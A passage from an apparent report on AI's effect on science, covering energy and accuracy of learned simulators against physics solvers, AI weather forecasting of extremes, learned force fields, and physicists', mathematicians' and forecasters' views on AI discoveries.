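Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, give figures for a realistic example. Among 13 climate models with published measurements, the median model uses 89 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy per simulated year. Suppose a group wants to imitate such a model and needs 100 simulated years of training data, which take 8,900 kWh. Suppose also that its network costs as much as GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. By a rough estimate, GraphCast took 2,900 kWh to train and uses 0.0011 kWh for a five-day forecast, or about 0.08 kWh for a year. The group then breaks even after

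(8,900 + 2,900) / (89 − 0.08) = 133 simulated years

| Simulated years needed | Energy with the solver (kWh) | Energy with the network, including data and training (kWh) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,900 | 11,808 | none |
| 1,000 | 89,000 | 11,880 | 7.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 890,000 | 12,600 | 71-fold |
| no limit | – | – | about 1,100-fold |

The 1,100-fold saving in the last row comes from comparing single runs, but a group that needs to simulate only 100 years would do better without the network. The group would also have to redo the calculation whenever it needs new training data, for instance to simulate a climate with much more carbon dioxide.

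### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

How much computation a learned simulator saves per run depends on which solver it is compared with, and in fluid dynamics researchers have often chosen a weak one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and related equations. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver (79%) had compared against a weak one.

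They proposed two rules for a fair comparison. One is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a solver with a grid of 64 × 64 cells produces the training data. A grid of 8 × 8 cells has 64 times fewer cells and allows time steps 8 times longer, so the same solver runs 512 times faster on it, with larger errors. If the network is 1,000 times faster than the fine run but only as accurate as the coarse one, it is only about twice as fast as a solver of equal accuracy.

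The other rule is to compare the network with an efficient solver for the same equation. This is hard because even specialists struggle to predict which solver will be fastest.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the solver beat the network in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Problem | Original claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
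|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions, with a different network | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Transport in one dimension, as in the earlier smoke example | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, which solvers use to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

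The 14 papers that passed both rules tended to claim smaller gains, such as running two to five times faster. Only 4 of the 82 papers reviewed reported that their network did worse than a solver. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 95% mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that the published papers are not a reliable guide to how well these methods work.

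Their search ended in April 2023, and they deliberately left out weather and climate. Some later work has been more encouraging about accuracy. In *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025), Felix Koehler and Nils Thuerey showed that a network trained only on a coarse solver's output can be more accurate than that solver when both are compared with a finer one. A network can therefore avoid some of the numerical errors in its training data, but not errors in the solver's equations. A more accurate network is not necessarily faster than the best solver.

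### Accuracy and cost of AI weather models

Weather forecasting offers a fairer comparison. Researchers usually compare AI weather models with the physics-based model run by the European forecasting centre ECMWF, and check the forecasts against the actual weather. Many meteorologists consider the ECMWF model the best in the world.

ECMWF now runs an AI model alongside its physics model every day. It introduced the AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics model. Its precipitation forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns used to take five to ten years to improve that much.

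ECMWF found that the AI ensemble improved forecasts by up to 25%, but made them worse high in the atmosphere. Findings conflict on how well AIFS forecasts wind near the ground. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the physics ensemble was substantially better at every forecast range before statistical correction. ECMWF's advisory committee found that AIFS forecast wind better, especially over Europe, with larger benefits over flat land. The result may depend on the region and the observations used.

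An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics chip, whereas a physics model needs a supercomputer. Its energy advantage is less certain, because Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of energy use per forecast for any leading AI model. They cite an estimate that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics model over a year of operation, including training.

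Most of an AI model's energy goes on training. Running GraphCast four times a day for a year takes less than 2 kWh, compared with 2,900 kWh for training it. The same method of estimation gives training figures of about 62,000 kWh for Huawei's Pangu-Weather and about 37 kWh for an early model by Ryan Keisler. None of these figures includes the energy used to produce the training data. Weather is an unusually favourable case for learned simulators because decades of data already existed and forecasters need new runs every day.

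AI models are also moving beyond the usual forecast range. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, such forecasts are mainly useful for averages over a week or more.

### Record-breaking weather

Average errors show little about how accurately a network simulates the rarest events, which often matter most. Rare events are also a good test of whether the network works in conditions outside its training data.

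*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's physics model. The AI models were mostly more accurate on ordinary days, but the physics model was more accurate at almost every forecast range when temperatures or winds broke the 1979 to 2017 record for that place and month. The study found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

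Part of this gap arises because the AI models were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37 °C or 43 °C. A forecast of 40 °C is wrong by 3 °C either way, so its average squared error is 9. A forecast of 43 °C is exactly right half the time and wrong by 6 °C otherwise, so its average squared error is 18. The network therefore learns to predict 40 °C and misses the possible record. A single run of a physics model does not average the possible outcomes and may well produce 43 °C.

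Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this made the earlier comparison unfair. They compared ensembles instead, which give probabilities. Their two AI systems were WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, both from Google, and they used forecasts for 2022. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

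(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat records and GenCast 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

A simple statistical correction, based on the physics ensemble's past errors, reduced its share of missed records to 9–16%, so much of its weakness was a bias that forecasters can easily remove. But the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, and both AI systems improved on the original score by more than that.

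The result also depends on which dataset is used to identify records. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather from which most AI models learn, contained 622,799. Only 317,268 appeared in both. When the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI systems no longer had a consistent lead. They also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and WeatherNext 2 was again better than the physics ensemble, by 10% or 19% depending on the time of day.

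Based on the station data, the best AI ensembles probably now forecast record heat better than the physics ensemble. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, so this may not be true of cold or wind. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles too and suspects they have similar limits. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the more optimistic view of AI. It evaluated how much useful information each single forecast contained, and GraphCast and FuXi scored higher than the physics model for most kinds of extreme.

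Predicting a local record is also a fairly mild test of extrapolation. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, so the network's training data probably include similar weather from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past ones in other regions.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of them, the AI model WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble was within about 10% of the reference. The AI model apparently learned this bias from ERA5, its original training data, which also makes cyclones too weak. Its forecast winds stayed close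 to those in ERA5 even after further training on more detailed data.

### Molecules and materials

Learned force fields, like those that AlphaEvolve sped up, skip the slowest part of a molecular simulation, which is solving for the electrons. Chemists run density functional calculations on many arrangements of atoms, and a network learns to predict the energy from the arrangement alone. Most such networks write the energy as a sum with one term for each atom:

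E = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_n

Each term in the energy E depends only on nearby atoms. The force on an atom is the rate at which E falls as the atom moves. Because each atom has a limited number of neighbours, the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms, n, while in standard density functional methods it grows in proportion to n³. Going from 100 atoms to 1,000 multiplies the computation by 10 for the force field and by 1,000 for the density functional calculation.

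*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset*, from Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others, shows how much computation it can take to produce training data. The dataset contains more than 100 million density functional calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours. Its makers say that force fields trained on such data can give results of similar quality about 10,000 times faster.

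Even this enormous amount of computation can be made up for quickly. A simulation of moving atoms typically advances by one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) per step, and without a force field each step would need its own density functional calculation. Simulating 100 nanoseconds would therefore take 100 million calculations. Leaving aside the computation used for training, and assuming molecules of similar size, a force field used for 100 nanoseconds of simulated motion saves as much computation as it took to produce its training data. Many protein simulations are longer than that.

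The accuracy of a force field depends on how well it reproduces the density functional calculations and how well those calculations describe real molecules. Chemists often aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold. If the density functional calculations are off by 3 kilocalories per mole, a force field that reproduces them perfectly will have the same error.

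Force fields also become less reliable outside their training data. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three general-purpose force fields on surfaces, defects and other unusual arrangements. All three tended to underestimate forces, probably because most of the training data came from atoms close to their resting positions. A small amount of new data corrected much of the error, but producing that data required running the solver again.

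A learned density functional makes the underlying calculation more accurate instead of avoiding it. It uses a neural network for E_xc, the term in density functional theory whose exact form nobody knows. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes Microsoft's Skala, which was trained on a large set of much more accurate and computationally demanding quantum calculations. Skala reached chemical accuracy for the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, using about as much computation as simpler functionals. It may not be as accurate for metals or large molecules.

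Some speed-ups described as AI come from numerical methods rather than learned simulators. SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025) reports on THOR, a program that calculates the properties of crystals more than 400 times faster than earlier simulations at Los Alamos, with the same results. THOR has to add up the contributions of all possible arrangements of the atoms, which is a sum with thousands of dimensions. It does this by breaking a table of values that is too large to handle into a chain of small ones. THOR can take its energies from a learned force field, but the speed-up comes from the chain of tables, which is a numerical method.

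### How AI weather models depend on physics models

ECMWF's AI model was trained on ERA5 and on ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, according to *AIFS 1.1.0*. Both combine observations with short forecasts from a physics model. ERA5 therefore contains information about the real atmosphere that no solver could supply alone, which helps explain how a network trained on it can beat the physics model. It also contains some of the physics model's errors.

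The AI model also needs the physics model every day, because each forecast starts from the latest of these estimates. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics model, with better treatment of sea ice and of how the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the existing AI model started from the new estimates, its forecasts got worse, and its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The new estimates were closer to reality, but they differed from the ones the network had learned from.

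ECMWF had to retrain the network. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, used five months of data from early versions of the new physics model. Finishing the training on these data alone did not work well, so they mixed in older data, which solved most of the problem. However, Arctic temperature errors, measured against each physics model's own estimate, were still around 30% larger than before the upgrade. The network had not fully learned the effect of snow on sea ice, and Chantry and colleagues expect more data to help.

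The upgrade is an example of part of the simulation loop. Better physics models produce better training data, which can lead to a better learned simulator some months later. So far, information has flowed mostly from physics models to learned simulators, but it may begin to flow the other way too. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) notes that several groups are developing hybrid systems, in which an AI forecast gently steers a physics model's large-scale weather patterns while the physics model computes the details.

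ECMWF is also trying to forecast without the physics model. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts the weather directly from satellite and other measurements, without a physics-based estimate of the current state. If such systems become as accurate as AIFS, upgrades to the physics model will no longer disrupt learned forecasts, though they will still depend on measurements.

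Climate projection is harder because there are no measurements of the future climate. A network has to learn about warmer conditions from solver runs, so it can reproduce the solver's mistakes, and there are no observations to correct them. Colfescu and colleagues say AI has made slower progress here than in weather forecasting. Many groups therefore use networks for only some of the processes in a climate model and keep the physical equations for the rest.

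Learned simulators could still help climate models indirectly. A climate centre could use them for routine runs, use the computing time saved for a few very detailed solver runs, and train the next network on those. Across 159 models since 1995, Colfescu and colleagues found that errors fell by 13.5% each time computing doubled, though this includes the effect of better science over the same period. At that rate, each halving of the error takes 28 times as much computing, so the centre would need another 28-fold saving each time. The benefit would also vary between variables. Over the period, errors in surface temperature fell 2.7-fold, but errors in precipitation fell by only 7%.

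### Using a network to search for rare heat waves

A learned simulator can be useful even when its own answers are wrong. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how often a climate model produces heat waves so extreme that they occur once in thousands of years. Most climate models run far too slowly to produce enough of these heat waves by direct simulation.

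A network trained on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model, forecast at regular intervals how each of 400 PlaSim runs starting in early July would develop. The program copied the runs that seemed to be heading for an August heat wave and stopped some of the others. To keep the probabilities correct, it gave each copy less weight. If it turned one run into four, for example, each counted a quarter as much.

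With 400 runs, this method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary runs gave reliable frequencies only for heat waves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. Lancelin and colleagues could check this because PlaSim is fast enough to run 50,000 times. When they used the network alone for 50,000 runs, it gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The network could predict which runs were promising well enough to be useful, but it could not replace the physics model.

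Dividing the work this way avoids the main weakness of learned simulators. PlaSim calculates every heat wave, so a bad prediction by the network wastes computing time but does not bias the result. For the rarest events, the method needed about a hundredth of the computing that ordinary runs did, although by one measure the gain for France was only 10- to 25-fold.

The 100-fold figure leaves out the training data. Each run lasted about 37 days, so the new method's 400 runs cover roughly 40 simulated years, while 50,000 runs cover about 5,000. With the 100 years of training data, the new method's total is roughly 140 years, a 36-fold reduction. The reduction grows if researchers use the same network for other regions, as Lancelin and colleagues did for France and the American Midwest.

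The simulated heat waves could also be used to train the next network, giving it many more examples of extreme events. Lancelin and colleagues suggest this but have not yet shown that it works. The method also doesn't make PlaSim more realistic. If PlaSim's heat waves are too mild, the method will precisely estimate how often those mild heat waves occur in PlaSim.

### Whether learned simulators have led to new physical ideas

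There seems to be no well-documented case of a learned simulator giving researchers a new physical idea that then improved simulation, although nobody appears to have searched for such cases systematically. Rare-event sampling gives better statistics without a new idea. A learned density functional improves simulation, but what it has learned is spread across a neural network's parameters, which chemists cannot easily interpret.

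Two cases from climate science come close. In both, researchers used machine learning to find an equation that people could read. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures* (2020), Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton studied ocean eddies, swirls too small for the grids of many climate models. They ran a detailed ocean simulation and had an algorithm choose, from a list of possible terms, the few that best described how the eddies push on larger currents. The resulting formula improved the statistics of a coarser ocean model, but that model was idealised, and the formula resembled some that theorists had already proposed.

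Arthur Grundner and colleagues did something similar for clouds in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2024). They used output from a global simulation detailed enough to represent individual storms, and searched for a simple equation that predicts how much of a grid cell is cloudy. Their best equation has only 11 adjustable numbers and is about as accurate as a neural network. One of its terms depends on how quickly humidity changes with height, which helps it predict the low, flat clouds over cool oceans that climate models often get wrong. In 2025 the group put the equation into a full climate model and reduced the model's cloud cover errors.

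The cloud equation is the stronger case because it improved a full climate model and the improvement has a physical explanation. Getting from the detailed simulation to the better climate model took a few years, compared with almost thirty from Lorenz's paper to routine ensemble forecasts. However, the data in both cases came from conventional solvers, so machine learning helped with the step from simulation to idea, not with the simulation itself. Both cases also completed the loop only once. A second turn would require the improved climate model to lead to another equation, but a coarse model cannot show what happens inside its own grid cells, so the next cloud equation will probably need another detailed solver run or new measurements of clouds.

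## What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert opinion is the main evidence on how AI will affect science after 2026 and on which results matter, because measurements cannot yet answer the first question and are a poor guide to the second. Some experts describe what they have seen, and others guess about the future. Several of them get free computing from the companies whose models they are judging.

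### Interviews with theoretical physicists

In the autumn of 2026, Kagan-Kans interviewed seven experts about AI in theoretical physics. They were chosen for an article on AI, so they are not a representative sample of physicists, but they largely agree that calculation has become much faster. Juan Maldacena said that more and more physicists use AI for calculations they would once have considered too long. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running around the clock and has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers each day. It comments on almost every one. Karch had also written one of the faulty solutions that Astra corrected in TheoPhysEval. During his interview, Matthew Schwartz counted 20 AI sessions running on his computer. According to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article based on the interviews, each session was working on a different problem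 with 10 to 20 agents, so he had a few hundred agents running in total.

OpenAI gives Karch an expensive subscription. Anthropic gave Schwartz extra computing, although he could not say in advance how he would use it, and published his essay about supervising Claude on its website. These benefits may make both men more favourable to AI. Their accounts of faster calculation are still credible because they fit the test scores and the surge in theory papers, but their forecasts have no similar evidence behind them.

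Suvrat Raju does not plan a second version of TheoPhysEval. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans. Researchers can still give AI open problems, but Raju does not consider that an evaluation.

The physicists also described two ways AI could slow research. Karch said that anyone who hears a good idea can now set agents to work on it immediately, so people with big ideas have to be more secretive. If they are, more groups will unknowingly work on the same problem. AI could also disrupt training, because Karch believes that students come to understand concepts by doing many routine calculations, and he does not see how they could skip that stage. Raju has stopped taking doctoral students until he has a better idea of what they will face. If people still have to choose the questions in ten years, a shortage of physicists with good judgement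 could slow research.

### When physics might catch up with mathematics

Some physicists whom Scott Aaronson knows guess that physics is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics, which would put AI's first major discovery in physics in 2027. Aaronson says mathematics came first because AI companies train their models on problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics and programming have plenty of those. Physics may therefore take longer where answers can't be checked this way.

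Schwartz is more confident. He wrote in *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet". In October 2026 he predicted that by summer 2027 it would do most of the creative steps and write whole papers alone. The forecast is useful because readers will soon be able to check it.

Quantum gravity is the hardest case. Physicists want one theory that covers gravity, which general relativity describes, and the other forces, which quantum mechanics describes. Daniel Harlow of MIT pointed out that no computer can certify that a theory of quantum gravity is correct, and that nobody knows what the rules for judging it would be. To observe gravity's quantum effects directly, physicists would need a machine about 10^15 times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider. With today's technology, its radius would be hundreds of light years. Karch thinks the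 field lacks experiments, not ideas. If so, AI that produces more ideas would do little to speed up discovery there.

On 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. Several of its calculations and proofs came out of months of work with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens. The next day, Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper does not come close to establishing such a theory.

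The paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts from general relativity and turns its quantities into quantum operators. In classical physics, position times momentum equals momentum times position. In quantum mechanics they differ:

xp − px = iħ

where x is position, p is momentum, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. A single classical formula can therefore correspond to several quantum theories, depending on the order of its terms. There is also no guarantee that any of these theories turns back into general relativity at large scales.

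Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. By their count, the paper solves one minor obstacle out of 21, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of the count, and he works on a rival theory of gravity, but the objections are specific enough for other physicists to check.

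Oppenheim also proposes three quick tests for any future candidate:

- It should give the correct entropy of a black hole by counting the black hole's microscopic states. The expected answer is S = kA/4ℓ², where A is the area of the horizon, k is Boltzmann's constant and ℓ is the Planck length, about 10^(−35) metres.
- Its predictions should not depend on the coordinates that physicists use to label points in space and time.
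- It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible.

Tests like these, some of which AI could run, could eliminate many bad theories with little effort. But several competing theories might pass all three, so the tests could not identify the right one.

### Physics that people cannot understand

Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what would happen if AI produced answers in physics that people can't understand. Schwartz expects this soon. He thinks physicists will no longer be able to follow what AI is doing by about a year after it starts writing whole papers alone.

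The physicists disagreed about whether they would accept an answer to quantum gravity if it ended the era of human physics. Schwartz would accept it, and Maldacena doesn't mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said he would probably not even look at the answer. Raju was asked a less drastic question, but thinks physicists would certainly welcome it if someone told them what dark matter is.

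Understanding an AI system's argument matters more for some problems than for others. If a system predicted a dark matter particle with a particular mass, using an argument nobody could follow, experimenters could still look for the particle. If they found it, physicists would have learned something important before they understood the argument. Physicists have no such experiment for quantum gravity, so they would have almost no way to judge an argument about it except by following it.

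### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

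The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large volume of statements marked true or false could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to credit earlier work. They grant, however, that AI could speed up understanding.

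They have a personal stake, because AI threatens the skills that made them famous. But not all of them were hostile to AI beforehand. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, and he does not want to tell them their attitude is wrong. OpenAI gives Gowers free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

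Gowers also gives a good example of what people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by writing down the differences between successive cubes:

- cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64
- differences: 1, 7, 19, 37
- differences of those: 6, 12, 18
- and again: 6, 6

He noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row, equal to n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The pattern later helped him understand polynomials, though it did not prove the theorem. Someone who only asked an AI system whether the theorem was true would have missed the pattern.

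Others see a solved problem as progress even before people understand the proof. In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, mathematicians can also build on a machine's formally verified proof. Nguyen works for one of the companies that the declaration criticises, but his argument does not depend on that.

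The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar case in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He argues that mathematicians should celebrate an AI's solution as much as a person's. They had worked on Navier–Stokes for so long, he reasons, that they should already have had most of the benefits of trying. This is unconvincing for Navier–Stokes, because the method behind OpenAI's proof was only a few years old and people were still learning from the problem when AI solved it.

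M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but also blames mathematicians' own institutions. He argues that universities have long judged young mathematicians by their publication lists, so they have little reason to complain that machines have become good at producing results.

Much of this dispute is about values, so counting solved problems cannot settle it. It resembles the disagreement between Laudan, who measures scientific progress by solved problems, and Dellsén, who measures it by understanding. But the medallists also predict that mass-produced answers could leave mathematicians with fewer new ideas. Researchers could test this by tracking how often later work uses the methods in AI proofs. The little evidence so far is mixed. The Jacobian counterexample has led to little new work, but one argument in OpenAI's October release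 led to the Riemann proof within weeks.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts more systematically. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy organisations who make forecasts about AI every month. Open Philanthropy granted $1,071,000 for the panel as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

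LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's answers to questions about science, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so few of them are likely to do research in mathematics or physics. Some of the superforecasters earned that title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

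The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. About a year after these forecasts, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

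The outcome favours the experts who thought it more likely. For 2030, the most confident quarter gave it at least a 50% chance and the least confident quarter at most 10%. Because the first group gave the actual outcome at least five times the probability, by Bayes' rule the odds that its view of AI was the better one should rise at least fivefold. A 10% forecast is not necessarily wrong, however, since one in ten events given that probability should happen.

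Many of the optimistic experts cited a January 2025 statement by the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need a year or a year and a half. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. A company other than DeepMind produced the solution 20 months after the chief executive's statement. In this case, he was much closer to the truth despite his commercial interest, so it would be a mistake to ignore what AI companies predict.

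Some of the pessimists were forecasting something slower than a proof, because they counted the Clay Institute's two-year wait before it awards a prize. Wording also matters on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The 18 forecasters gave a median date of August 2035. Forecasters gave a 38% chance on another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

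| Forecast | Estimate | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | AI helped to solve two in 2026 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | OpenAI's agents proved a blow-up in Navier–Stokes |
| AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | August 2035 | depends on publication and on how independent the AI was |
| Share of physics, materials science and medical papers that engage with AI in 2030 | about 30% | not due |
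| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2030 | 5% | not due |
| The same share in 2040 | 25% | not due |

The forecast about papers starts from 3% in 2022. The forecast of 30% looks low next to mathematics, where about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026, but the panel's question also covers other fields and counts only papers whose abstracts show that they engage with AI. It might therefore miss papers by researchers who use AI as routinely as they use a computer.

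The forecasts about drugs depend much more on slow steps outside AI's control. One forecaster noted that drug approval takes a median of more than ten years. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drugs, with a median of 45% for 2040. Faster proofs in mathematics are only a weak reason to raise these numbers, because they don't shorten clinical trials.

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

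When experts disagree with a recent measurement of what AI can do, the measurement deserves more weight. Kevin Buzzard's doubts about long proofs, for example, were out of date within four months. Experts can also misjudge their own experience, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person's forecasts on ten questions may reflect a single belief about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected very capable AI before 2030 also predicted faster progress on benchmarks. The panel's underestimate in mathematics does not show that it has underestimated AI's effect on science as a whole, which also depends on laboratories and regulators.

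Opinion is more valuable where researchers have nothing better to measure. Soon after a proof appears, only specialists can tell whether it contains a useful idea, and any estimate of the discovery rate requires that judgement. Their judgement is most reliable when they have read the proof and say exactly what is new in it, as David Harvey did for integer multiplication.

### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

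DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can make a major conceptual discovery. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026), which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The test is difficult but fair in one important respect, because the system could check its answer against data from before 1911. Astronomers knew that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

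6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century. The mathematics of curved spaces that Einstein needed was also in print by 1911.

Running the test properly would be hard. A single later document in the training data could reveal the answer, and so could a prompt from someone who knows it. Far less text is also available from before 1911 than from the modern internet, so a system might fail because it had learned too little physics rather than because it lacked creativity. Nobody seems to have reported a system that passes.

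A pass would be strong evidence that AI can invent a new physical concept, an ability none of the controlled tests has measured, but it would not show how much AI would speed up physics. Einstein had a known discrepancy to explain, and 1919 measurements of starlight bending near the Sun soon supported his theory, whereas physicists working on quantum gravity have neither advantage.

### The Genesis Mission

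The US government's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, aims to "double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade", according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*. The plan is to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and data in one platform. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, repeated the goal in June 2026.

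Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2% a year. How ambitious this goal is depends on what the government measures. Mathematicians posted more than twice as many papers in September 2026 as a year earlier, so they have already met the goal if it is measured by number of papers. On Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. If that trend continued for a decade, productivity would fall to 59% of its present level, so to double it from today's level, AI would have to raise it to 3.4 times what it would otherwise be.

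The Genesis Mission's progress so far consists of plans and resources. The Department of Energy published 26 AI challenges in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). In July it selected its first projects, nearly 300 in total, and announced them in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department also reports more than $800 million in commitments from partners and a consortium that includes its 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations.

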